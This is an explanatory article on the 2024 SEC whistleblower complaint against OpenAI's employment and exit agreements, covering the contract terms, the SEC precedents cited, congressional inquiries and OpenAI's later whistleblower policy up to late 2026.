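# The 2024 SEC whistleblower complaint over OpenAI's employee agreements

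## OpenAI's agreements and the law on reporting to regulators, up to June 2024

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of securities, that OpenAI's employment and exit agreements unlawfully discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, had apologised the previous month for the terms it set for departing employees. Some of those employees believed that its technology could become dangerous. The Washington Post made the complaint public on 13 July 2024, using a letter it obtained from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley.

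### What staff signed on joining and on leaving

New OpenAI employees signed a Confidential Information and Invention Assignment Agreement. This was a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids sharing a company's confidential information and is common in the technology industry. Employees who received equity, a stake in the company's value, were also bound by the agreements of the holding companies through which OpenAI issued it.

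Equity often made up most of what an OpenAI employee expected to earn. It vests in stages, as the employee stays for set periods. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three years. Vox reported on 22 May 2024 that start-up employees tend to regard vested equity as theirs for good, like last month's salary.

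Section 7.5(c) of OpenAI's Aestas agreement, by contrast, gave a departing member 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If the member did not sign, all their units, including vested ones, were reduced to zero, and they had to return any payments received on them since leaving. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and the contract that OpenAI gave to people who left went well beyond the promise not to sue over past events that a general release ordinarily contains. Someone who read the clause on joining might not have expected this.

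In 2024 OpenAI (2024) sent departing staff a separation letter and a contract headed "General Release", which together made up the exit agreement. All that the employee got for signing was to keep units that had already vested. In return the employee:

- gave up every claim against OpenAI that the law allows a person to give up, including claims for whistleblowing (paragraph 6);
- agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family (paragraph 10);
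- agreed not to disclose proprietary information, which took in OpenAI's policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies", without written consent from the chief operating officer (paragraph 12);
- agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI, its officers or its investors to any third party (paragraph 14).

Paragraph 14 was a non-disparagement clause, which forbade criticising the company, even with public or true information, and had no end date. It applied only to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so a former employee could have argued that sober, factual criticism was allowed. Few people would have wanted to test that argument, because under paragraph 11 OpenAI could recover the equity itself and its legal fees from anyone who broke the agreement.

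The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper made these terms public on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Piper (2024) reported that the agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the NDA existed violated it, which helps explain why outsiders had heard so little about the terms. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees in a message leaked to Vox that the equity provision had been in place since 2019.

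The second Vox report described how OpenAI got people to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the separation letter allowed 60 days for the release. When one departing employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within the seven days. Another, who had asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity". One former employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel that person's units and warned instead of exclusion from future tender offers, the occasional sales in which a private company lets staff turn equity into cash. The Aestas agreement supported this threat too, since section 7.9 let the company's manager decide who could take part. Equity that its owner can never sell is worth little, so the new threat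 had much the same force as the old one. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. To keep the vested units, Kokotajlo had to sign exit papers agreeing never to criticise OpenAI again. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose the units after 60 days.

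TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million. Kokotajlo wrote on the forum LessWrong that it made up about 85 percent of the family's net worth, and confirmed to another user that this meant giving up $85 for every $15 the family kept.

By refusing the exit agreement, Kokotajlo kept the right to say that OpenAI was behaving recklessly, but not the right to publish internal information that might have proved it. The confidentiality agreement from the start of the job still applied, as Kokotajlo pointed out in the same discussion.

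### The reversal of May 2024

OpenAI first responded publicly after Piper's article appeared, when a spokesperson said that the company had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. On 18 May the chief executive, Sam Altman, posted an apology. He wrote that a provision about "potential equity cancellation" should never have been in any document, that OpenAI had never used it, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

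That last claim is hard to assess. Altman signed the Aestas agreement, including section 7.5(c), on 10 April 2023, and Kwon signed the separation letter with the 60-day warning. A signature does not prove that the signer read every clause of a long contract, and OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got there without Altman's knowledge. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, later accused Altman of lying to employees about how much Altman knew of the company's practices. Markov made the accusation in a sworn declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

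Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, took questions from staff on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The same day, OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. It sent notices to former staff on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quoted their assurance that OpenAI had not cancelled and would not cancel vested units "regardless of whether you executed the agreement".

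OpenAI's statement that it never took anyone's equity is compatible with Kokotajlo's account. Sixty days from an April resignation would have ended on 31 May at the earliest, a week after the notices, and the notices covered people who had refused to sign. But the statement did not address the main criticism, that the threat had kept people quiet.

The reversal was also incomplete. Paragraph 19 of the General Release allowed amendments only in a writing signed by both parties, so former staff had some reason to wonder how firmly a one-sided email bound the company, though a court might well have held OpenAI to it. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as others and that it did not "expect that to change", which is weaker than a promise. OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism, but the NDAs stayed in force and its rules on confidential information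 were unchanged.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others addressed the remaining restrictions in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The letter argued that AI companies know far more than the public about the risks of their systems, have only weak duties to share what they know with governments, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. It also argued that until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four current OpenAI employees. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

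The signatories asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise such concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
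3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise risk-related concerns with those bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had just conceded most of the first demand. The fourth was the contentious one. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that it would in effect let safety staff disclose confidential material on their own judgement, that such disclosures from a frontier laboratory could themselves be dangerous, and that product teams would stop confiding in colleagues who claimed this right. The letter does limit the demand, as the signatories accept that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found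 the signatories' public allegations thin, but noted that their NDAs might be the reason. In reply to the letter, OpenAI said that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It had also created a hotline for anonymous concerns.

The letter's signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focused on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. They also wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. This overstated the agreements' legal effect, because federal law already protected some confidential reports to the government regardless of what an employee had signed.

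### The law on reporting to the SEC

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis. Anyone with original information about a possible violation of the securities laws can send the agency a tip. The SEC must, with limited exceptions, keep the tipster's identity confidential, and a tipster who files through a lawyer can stay anonymous even to the agency until it is time to pay an award. If the information leads to an enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the tipster between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. The awards are meant to offset the career risk that usually comes with reporting an employer.

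In 2011 the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17(a) to stop employers from undermining its tip programme with contracts that forbid tips. Under the rule, "no person may take any action to impede" someone who wants to contact the SEC's staff directly about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to block such contact, or threatening to enforce one, counts as impeding it. The words "no person" cover private companies such as OpenAI as well as listed ones. "Any action to impede" is broad enough to cover a contract that an employer has never enforced, and the SEC has read it that way in earlier cases. The rule applies only to communications about possible breaches of securities law, such as misleading investors, so it does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no such law.

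An employee who gives internal documents to an official might also fear a lawsuit for disclosing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The violation can be of any law, so the immunity covers more subjects than the SEC rule. It does not cover disclosures to journalists. Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information, or refer in the contract to a policy document that describes it. An employer that fails to do so cannot collect punitive damages or legal fees from that employee in a suit under the Act.

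None of this would have helped Kokotajlo criticise OpenAI in a newspaper. A company can ban public criticism without barring staff from talking to a regulator, and vice versa. The May scandal was mainly about public criticism, which Rule 21F-17(a) does not protect. The SEC complaint was about reports to the regulator, and OpenAI had not settled whether its NDAs left staff free to make them when it dropped its non-disparagement clauses. The two restraints can overlap, because a promise not to disparage a company to "any third party" includes the SEC unless the contract has a carve-out that expressly allows the signer to report to government agencies.

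Under paragraph 5 of the 2024 General Release, nothing in the release stopped the employee from "giving information to" any state or federal agency. OpenAI can fairly cite this carve-out, but other terms weakened it. In the same paragraph, the employee gave up any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued claims on the employee's behalf. Read strictly, this may not have been an award waiver (a clause giving up any government reward for a successful tip), because the SEC does not sue on a tipster's behalf and pays awards from its own fund. But a departing employee with seven days to sign could easily have read it as one. Paragraph 14 required an employee who received an order from a court or government agency to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly in writing. The carve-out also covered only the General Release. Under paragraph 12, the confidentiality agreement from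 the employee's first day remained "in full force and effect", so a former employee thinking of going to the SEC had to consult that agreement too.

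## The complaint and the letter to the SEC, June and July 2024

The whistleblowers approached the SEC through Stephen Kohn, a lawyer at Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a Washington firm that specialises in whistleblower cases. *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* describes the clients only as "one or more employees or former employees". The firm reviewed OpenAI's NDAs, concluded that they clearly violated the Dodd-Frank Act, and filed a formal complaint in June 2024. The complaint asked the SEC to investigate both the NDAs and any misconduct that the agreements might have scared staff out of reporting. On 1 July Kohn sent a seven-page letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, urging the commissioners to approve an investigation immediately.

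Kohn marked the letter "strictly confidential", but his firm released a redacted copy on 13 July, the day of the Washington Post's report. After that report, Senator Grassley's office also shared the letter with the Associated Press and said that legally protected whistleblowers had provided it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

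The title of Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), was slightly misleading, because only the letter had leaked. The firm kept the details of the complaint and the whistleblowers' identities confidential, and the public has not seen the agreements that Kohn filed as exhibits. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024) reported that the SEC would not confirm it had a complaint, saying it does not comment on "the existence or nonexistence of a possible whistleblower submission".

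Outsiders can therefore check Kohn's account of the law against earlier SEC orders, but they can check his account of OpenAI's contracts only against the papers that became public in May, which may be different versions. Kohn wrote that OpenAI had used a large number of improper NDAs over a long period, and that staff had to sign them to be hired as well as to receive severance payments. This suggests that the exhibits included hiring documents as well as exit agreements. Kohn also called the agreements "prior NDAs" and acknowledged that OpenAI was apparently already making changes.

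### The four alleged violations

Kohn listed four faults in the agreements and cited SEC orders for each. Some of the orders fit OpenAI's case better than others.

Kohn first alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses did not exempt reports of securities violations to the SEC. Reporting that a company has misled its investors is bound to disparage it, so an employee who took such a clause literally might expect to lose equity for making a report. As precedent Kohn cited the SEC's *In the Matter of The Brink's Company* (2022), an order against a firm that transports cash. This was an odd choice, since the order is about confidentiality clauses and does not mention disparagement. Brink's made new US staff promise not to give confidential information to any third party without written authorisation from an executive officer. In April 2015 an outside lawyer sent the company a memo recommending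 a carve-out for whistleblowers. A week later, the company's lawyers in Texas instead added a clause that made anyone who broke the agreement liable for $75,000 and the company's legal fees. Brink's used this version for four years, while hiring 2,000 to 3,000 people a year, and paid a $400,000 penalty. The Brink's agreement resembles OpenAI's exit agreement in that both threatened people who broke them with a large financial loss.

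An earlier SEC order against NeuStar, a Virginia technology company, is more relevant. According to the SEC's *Company Violated Rule Aimed at Protecting Potential Whistleblowers* (2016), NeuStar's severance agreements forbade former staff from any communication with the SEC or other regulators that "disparages, denigrates, maligns or impugns" the company. The law firm Constantine Cannon (2017) noted that at least 246 departing employees had such agreements and that a breach could cost them all but $100 of their severance pay. NeuStar paid $180,000 under the order.

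Even the NeuStar precedent does not settle the matter, because NeuStar's clause explicitly barred staff from disparaging the company to the SEC, while OpenAI's clause did not name any regulator. The carve-out in OpenAI's 2024 General Release also makes the disparagement allegation look weak. The allegation would be much stronger if the exhibits included older agreements without the carve-out.

Kohn's next allegation was that OpenAI required staff to get the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities. Employees under such a rule cannot report in secret, because they have to tell the employer first, and the employer can refuse. Kohn cited several orders, starting with the SEC's first case of this kind, *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015). KBR, an engineering company in Houston, had witnesses in its internal investigations sign a statement that they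 would not discuss their interviews without permission from its law department. Witnesses who discussed them without permission could lose their jobs. KBR paid $130,000.

The SEC's *In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc* (2016) dealt with exit papers, so it is more useful for judging OpenAI's. BlueLinx, a distributor of building products in Atlanta, barred departing staff from disclosing confidential information unless the law required it, and even then they had to notify its legal department. The SEC found that this forced people to choose between "identifying themselves to the company as whistleblowers" and possibly losing their severance pay. The agreement did say that nothing in it prevented an employee from filing a charge with the SEC if the law required the company to allow it, but BlueLinx still paid $265,000.

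OpenAI's General Release had terms on consent and notice comparable to BlueLinx's, but its carve-out was broader, which counts in OpenAI's favour. It covered giving information to an agency as well as filing a charge.

But the confidentiality agreement the employee signed on joining still applied, and a good clause in one document does not necessarily make up for a bad one in another. An article by Proskauer lawyers on the blog Regulatory and Compliance described a case in which a company's code of conduct allowed staff to report violations to the government, but its compliance manual barred them from contacting a regulator without approval. The SEC still alleged a violation. The allegation about consent could therefore succeed even if the General Release was adequate, provided that OpenAI's joining agreement had no carve-out of its own. The unpublished exhibits are especially important for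 this reason.

Kohn also argued that the agreements themselves broke securities law, and objected that OpenAI made staff keep them secret. Regulators usually learn of an unlawful clause in a private contract only when someone who signed the contract hands it over. If the contract is secret, signatories may believe that they cannot report the clause. OpenAI's General Release let staff discuss its terms with only a few people, and regulators were not among them.

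For this allegation Kohn relied on a case about customers. The SEC (2024) found that J.P. Morgan Securities, a brokerage and investment adviser, had asked clients who received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 to sign a release that required them to keep confidential both the release and all information about the disputed account. At least 362 clients had signed since 2020, for amounts between about $1,000 and $165,000. The release let clients answer questions from the SEC but not contact the agency on their own initiative, which the SEC held was not enough. The $18 million penalty was far larger than in the other cases, but J.P. Morgan was also a far larger company, and the SEC already supervised it as a broker. OpenAI's carve-out was better than J.P. Morgan's because it lets employees give information to an agency without waiting for a question. The J.P. Morgan order therefore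 supports the general principle more than it supports the charge against the 2024 General Release.

The fourth and last allegation was that OpenAI made employees waive compensation that Congress had meant for whistleblowers. Employees who sign such a waiver can still report, but those worried about future work have less reason to do so. Kohn cited five orders on this point, including the one against BlueLinx. About 160 people had signed BlueLinx agreements giving up "any monetary recovery" in connection with a complaint they might file with an agency. The SEC found that the company had thereby "removed the critically important financial incentives" of the SEC's whistleblower programme.

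OpenAI's wording was narrower than BlueLinx's, since it covered only recovery from claims that an agency pursued on the employee's behalf, and OpenAI could have reasonably argued that this difference mattered. But the BlueLinx clause did not mention whistleblower awards either, and the SEC objected to what a departing employee would have taken it to mean.

### Whether the precedents apply to OpenAI

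KBR, BlueLinx and Brink's all had shares on the New York Stock Exchange, whereas OpenAI in 2024 was a private company. Kohn's list of cases on award waivers left out an order that would have helped show that the rule also applies to private companies, even those with few former employees. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced that Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, had paid $225,000 to settle charges. According to the National Law Review, Monolith's separation agreements let former staff take part in government investigations but barred them from recovering "money damages or other individual legal or equitable relief" that an agency awarded. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* described it as the first such case against a private company and reported that 22 people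 had signed the agreements.

The SEC also does not have to show that a clause silenced anyone. In the KBR case, the agency said it knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from contacting the SEC, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce the statement. It found a violation because the language itself impeded reports. The SEC (2015) said that a blanket ban of this kind has "a potential chilling effect" on people's willingness to report. The Proskauer lawyers observed the same pattern across nearly two dozen later cases. OpenAI's main public defence in May, that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, would therefore not have answered the complaint.

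Kohn expected OpenAI to argue that it had already fixed the problem, and answered in advance with the KBR case. KBR amended its form and agreed to contact the employees who had signed the old one, but the SEC still penalised it. Kohn added that KBR had drafted its form before Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. The order states only that KBR used the form before the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011 and kept using it afterwards, and the violation was the continued use. But Kohn's main point, that correcting the problem does not prevent a penalty, is sound, and the J.P. Morgan case supports it. After SEC staff told J.P. Morgan about the violation, it rewrote its release and wrote to its clients, but still paid $18 million. The SEC considered these steps when it accepted the settlement, so a prompt correction may reduce a penalty.

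A more serious weakness is that the KBR, BlueLinx, Brink's and J.P. Morgan orders were all settlements. The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings, and three of the four orders state that the findings do not bind anyone else. The orders show how the SEC reads its own rule but not whether a judge would agree. After the KBR case, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2015) called the SEC's reading "surprisingly broad" and pointed out that no court had accepted it. The SEC's position was more established by 2024, after nine more years of cases, but a company with OpenAI's resources could have gone to court instead of paying a few hundred thousand dollars to settle.

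There was also some disagreement within the SEC about how far the rule extends. In *A Caution on the Limits of Authority* (Peirce, 2022), SEC commissioner Hester Peirce agreed that Brink's had broken the rule but objected to a settlement term that made the company promise not to restrict reports to any federal, state or local agency. She argued that the rule protects only communication with the SEC, and that the SEC "plainly lacks statutory authority" to demand more. The same objection could be raised against Kohn's letter, which complained of limits on reports to "federal authorities" and asked the SEC to affirm a right to report to other agencies as well. The SEC did, however, obtain the broader promise from Brink's, as it had from BlueLinx.

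### The wider legal arguments

Besides Rule 21F-17(a), Kohn's letter relied heavily on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 to direct federal agencies' work on AI. Kohn quoted the order's warnings about fraud, lost jobs and threats to national security, and wrote that it "requires nothing less" than swift enforcement of the SEC rule against AI companies. This was more an argument for giving OpenAI priority than a legal ground for penalising it, because the order told agencies to enforce existing laws and did not change what counts as impeding a report to the SEC. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed this argument but did not affect the SEC rule or the earlier cases.

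Kohn also asked the SEC to make sure that no one had violated 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), an obstruction of justice provision that Congress added in the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms of 2002. Under this provision, anyone who knowingly harms a person, including by interfering with their job, in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence can be imprisoned for up to ten years. The provision covers every federal offence and is in that respect much broader than the SEC's rule. But it applies to reprisals against people who have already reported something, and the four faults on Kohn's list were all contract terms. Kohn's public statement claimed only that the NDAs "potentially" violated the obstruction laws.

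Much of the letter was about the dangers of AI itself. Kohn argued that restrictive NDAs were "particularly egregious" in an industry whose products might threaten humanity, and that staff should be free to raise safety issues as well as violations of law. This went beyond the SEC rule, which covers only securities violations.

### What the whistleblowers asked the SEC to do

Kohn's firm summarised the requests in its press release. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to:

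- make OpenAI produce every contract that contained an NDA, so that the agency could inspect it;
- make OpenAI notify all past and current employees of its violations and of their right to report to the SEC;
- fine OpenAI for all the improper agreements;
- direct OpenAI to correct the "culture of secrecy" that its past conduct had created.

The request for notices had the best precedent. KBR, BlueLinx and Brink's all agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact people who had signed the old terms, and BlueLinx and Brink's also had to tell them that they could accept whistleblower awards. OpenAI's messages to former staff in May 2024 had released them from non-disparagement clauses but had not told them that they could take confidential documents to the SEC.

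The request for a fine covering every agreement was more ambitious. In the earlier cases the SEC set one penalty for all the conduct, and the amounts bore little relation to the number of people who had signed. J.P. Morgan's penalty comes to about $50,000 per known signer, Monolith's to about $10,000, BlueLinx's to about $1,500 and NeuStar's to about $700. What OpenAI might have had to pay is hard to predict from these figures.

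The penalties described here suggest that the whistleblowers could not count on a reward. Only J.P. Morgan's passed the $1 million mark above which the SEC pays awards. A case about OpenAI's NDAs might well have ended below that threshold unless the SEC also found the underlying misconduct that the complaint had asked it to look for. The firm had a long-standing interest in the issue. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the KBR investigation began with a complaint that Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto filed for Harry Barko, a former KBR employee.

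## How Grassley, OpenAI and the SEC responded, July 2024 to 2026

Senator Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had complained about restrictive NDAs for more than a decade, and he sided with the whistleblowers as soon as their letter became public. In a statement to Law360 (*SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, 2024), he said OpenAI seemed to be discouraging whistleblowers from coming forward and from collecting the rewards they were due, and that its NDAs "must change".

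His staff spoke to OpenAI's on 19 July and again on 29 July to request records. According to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Press Herald, they asked for documents about the company's past and current employment agreements, and OpenAI had not supplied them by 1 August. On that day Grassley (2024) sent Altman a letter with three questions and a deadline of 15 August:

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements? If so, Grassley wanted copies of the new versions.
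2. How many requests had OpenAI received from employees since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, what was each request about, and did OpenAI allow the disclosure?
3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and what were the basis and outcome of each?

The second question tested Kohn's allegation that staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to the government. Even one recorded request would have suggested that an employee thought consent was required. An answer of zero would have been harder to interpret, since an employee who distrusted OpenAI was unlikely to ask for permission. The first question was probably the most useful, because the revised contracts would show whether OpenAI had added exceptions for reports to regulators.

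Neither Grassley nor OpenAI appears to have published a written answer to his letter, though OpenAI may have answered in private. No second letter from Grassley to OpenAI on the subject is publicly known. He had little power to compel an answer in 2024, when he was the senior member of the minority party on the Senate Budget Committee and could not issue a subpoena on his own. He became chair of the Judiciary Committee in January 2025 and in May introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

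### The other congressional letters

Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues (2024) wrote to Altman on 22 July, before Grassley did. They asked mostly about safety testing and security, but three of their twelve questions dealt with the treatment of staff. They asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to give up any other contract term it could use to penalise public critics, such as the power to exclude them from tender offers. They also noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and to give whistleblowers a way to report, and asked whether OpenAI followed the same rules.

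Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. NDTV (2024) reported his pledge that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except where the agreement was mutual. Kwon also wrote that the employee handbook allowed staff to report to any government agency and prohibited retaliation. He added that OpenAI had told staff in May about the end of the non-disparagement terms, written to them again in July, and updated the relevant documents that month.

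In a letter to Altman on 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) asked which document would govern if the handbook and an employment agreement conflicted. This mattered because Kohn had complained about the contracts, while Kwon's assurance about reports to agencies was based on the handbook. Warren and Trahan also requested every version of the handbook since January 2022, which would have shown whether OpenAI had allowed reports to agencies before the whistleblowers complained. They asked for a response by 22 August. OpenAI does not appear to have made the handbooks or the revised contracts public.

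### OpenAI's answers to the four allegations

OpenAI did not publicly answer Kohn's four allegations one by one. Its statements dealt mainly with the first, that its non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. Spokesperson Hannah Wong said in July that the company had "made important changes to our departure process to remove nondisparagement terms". On 1 August another spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said OpenAI had voided the terms "for all current and former employees back in May". Altman posted much the same that day and added that OpenAI had given up its right to cancel vested equity.

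Bourgeois and Altman did not mention the exception for mutual agreements that Kwon had described to the senators a day earlier. The exception may cover few people, but those who negotiate a mutual promise of silence are likely to include senior staff, who may know more than most about what the company told investors. Unless their agreements contain a carve-out, they face the problem Kohn described. Altman's post also addressed the cancellation of equity but not exclusion from tender offers, the other financial threat that Schatz and his colleagues had raised.

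Kohn's second allegation was that staff needed the company's consent to disclose confidential information to federal authorities. Bourgeois replied that OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency". This nearly answered the allegation, but a company can protect the right to report and still require staff to tell it first. The SEC had objected to that requirement in the BlueLinx case.

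OpenAI's later policies went further. In a version of its Raising Concerns Policy dated October 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it did not prohibit anyone from communicating with the SEC or other agencies, filing a complaint or providing documents to them. The policy did not mention consent or notice. However, it asked staff not to conduct their own "review or investigation" of a concern, which might have discouraged someone from collecting evidence for a tip.

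OpenAI (2026) dropped that request when it revised the policy on 12 January 2026, about a year and a half after the complaint. It told staff that they "do not need to notify OpenAI in advance" before reporting to an outside authority. This is its clearest answer to the allegation about consent. The new version also named Congress and the California attorney general among the authorities staff could report to.

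The third allegation concerned the secrecy of the agreements. OpenAI addressed it only by implication, since staff who may give the SEC documents may presumably give it their own contracts. But the 2026 policy lists as theft "taking OpenAI's documents outside of our IT system, unless protected by law". An employee who wants to send the SEC a contract or an internal memo therefore has to judge whether the law protects doing so. It often will, but many people would want to consult a lawyer first.

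OpenAI did not publicly respond to the allegation that it made employees waive whistleblower awards. Neither version of the policy includes a promise that staff may keep an award. OpenAI may have believed that its contracts never contained an award waiver, since paragraph 5 of the General Release did not mention awards, or it may have removed the clause in the July 2024 update. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct without seeing the revised contracts.

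### How much the raising-concerns policy protects

The 2026 policy covers a broader range of AI safety concerns than the earlier one. In 2024 OpenAI gave violations of law or company policy as its example of a safety concern. Since January 2026 the term has covered any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Staff can raise such a concern with the company's compliance team, which may pass it to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or may conclude that the right people have already made the decision.

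AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment by a group that works on AI whistleblowing, called the new version of the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version with outside experts and given OpenAI its findings, so it was partly judging how well the company had taken its advice. The ranking could also cover only policies that outsiders can read, and AIWI was still urging AI companies to publish theirs.

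The policy has two limits relevant to the complaint. First, its general terms apply only to people who currently work for OpenAI, and it mentions former employees only in an appendix on the European Union. However, on the web page that introduced the revision, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its confidentiality agreements with current and former employees still forbid them to reveal trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures". Rule 21F-17(a) also protects former employees regardless of the policy. Second, the policy protects reports to public authorities, but its general terms do not cover conversations with journalists or private research groups.

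OpenAI's treatment of three safety researchers drew attention to this second limit in October 2026. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang after it checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. According to OpenAI, the reason was that the three had broken company rules on handling sensitive information, and their safety concerns played no part. The researchers said they had never shared confidential information outside the company. They also claimed the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to speak up, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

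On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November.

The dispute does not show that OpenAI broke its policy. Redwood Research is not a public authority, and the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels" as misconduct. But an employee who read about the case might become more cautious about any outside contact, including contact the law protects.

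### What is known about the SEC's handling of the complaint

By early December 2026, no SEC investigation, closure or penalty concerning OpenAI's agreements had become public. The SEC usually investigates in private and seldom announces that it has dropped a case, so it may have an open investigation, have closed one, or never have started one. It does publish its orders when it penalises a company, so it has probably not penalised OpenAI over the agreements.

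The SEC could still bring a case. Federal law generally gives it five years to seek a civil penalty, which for an exit agreement signed in spring 2024 means until spring 2029. A wait of two and a half years since the complaint is not especially long for a case of this kind.

A share offering might provide more information. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported on 8 June 2026 that OpenAI had filed preliminary papers to become a publicly traded company. SEC staff review a confidential filing in private, but the company must publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public. The prospectus must describe important legal proceedings, including any the company knows a government authority is planning. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. The prospectus may not mention the NDAs, because a possible fine of a few hundred thousand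 dollars would be too small to matter to investors in so large a company.

The SEC did investigate OpenAI over a different matter. ABI's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes an inquiry into whether the company had misled its investors. The inquiry followed the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, when the directors said he was not "consistently candid in his communications". The SEC subpoenaed OpenAI that December and sought records from current and former officials and directors. Some people familiar with the inquiry called it a predictable response to the board's statement, and one said the SEC had not identified any particular statement by Altman as misleading.

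This inquiry began about six months before the whistleblowers complained, so it cannot have been a response to them. But it makes their complaint more relevant to the SEC's work, because OpenAI was asking potential witnesses to sign the General Release while the agency was looking into possible securities violations at the company. To answer Grassley's question about SEC investigations since 2023, OpenAI would have had to disclose this inquiry as well as any that resulted from the complaint.

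### The Foot Locker order of May 2026

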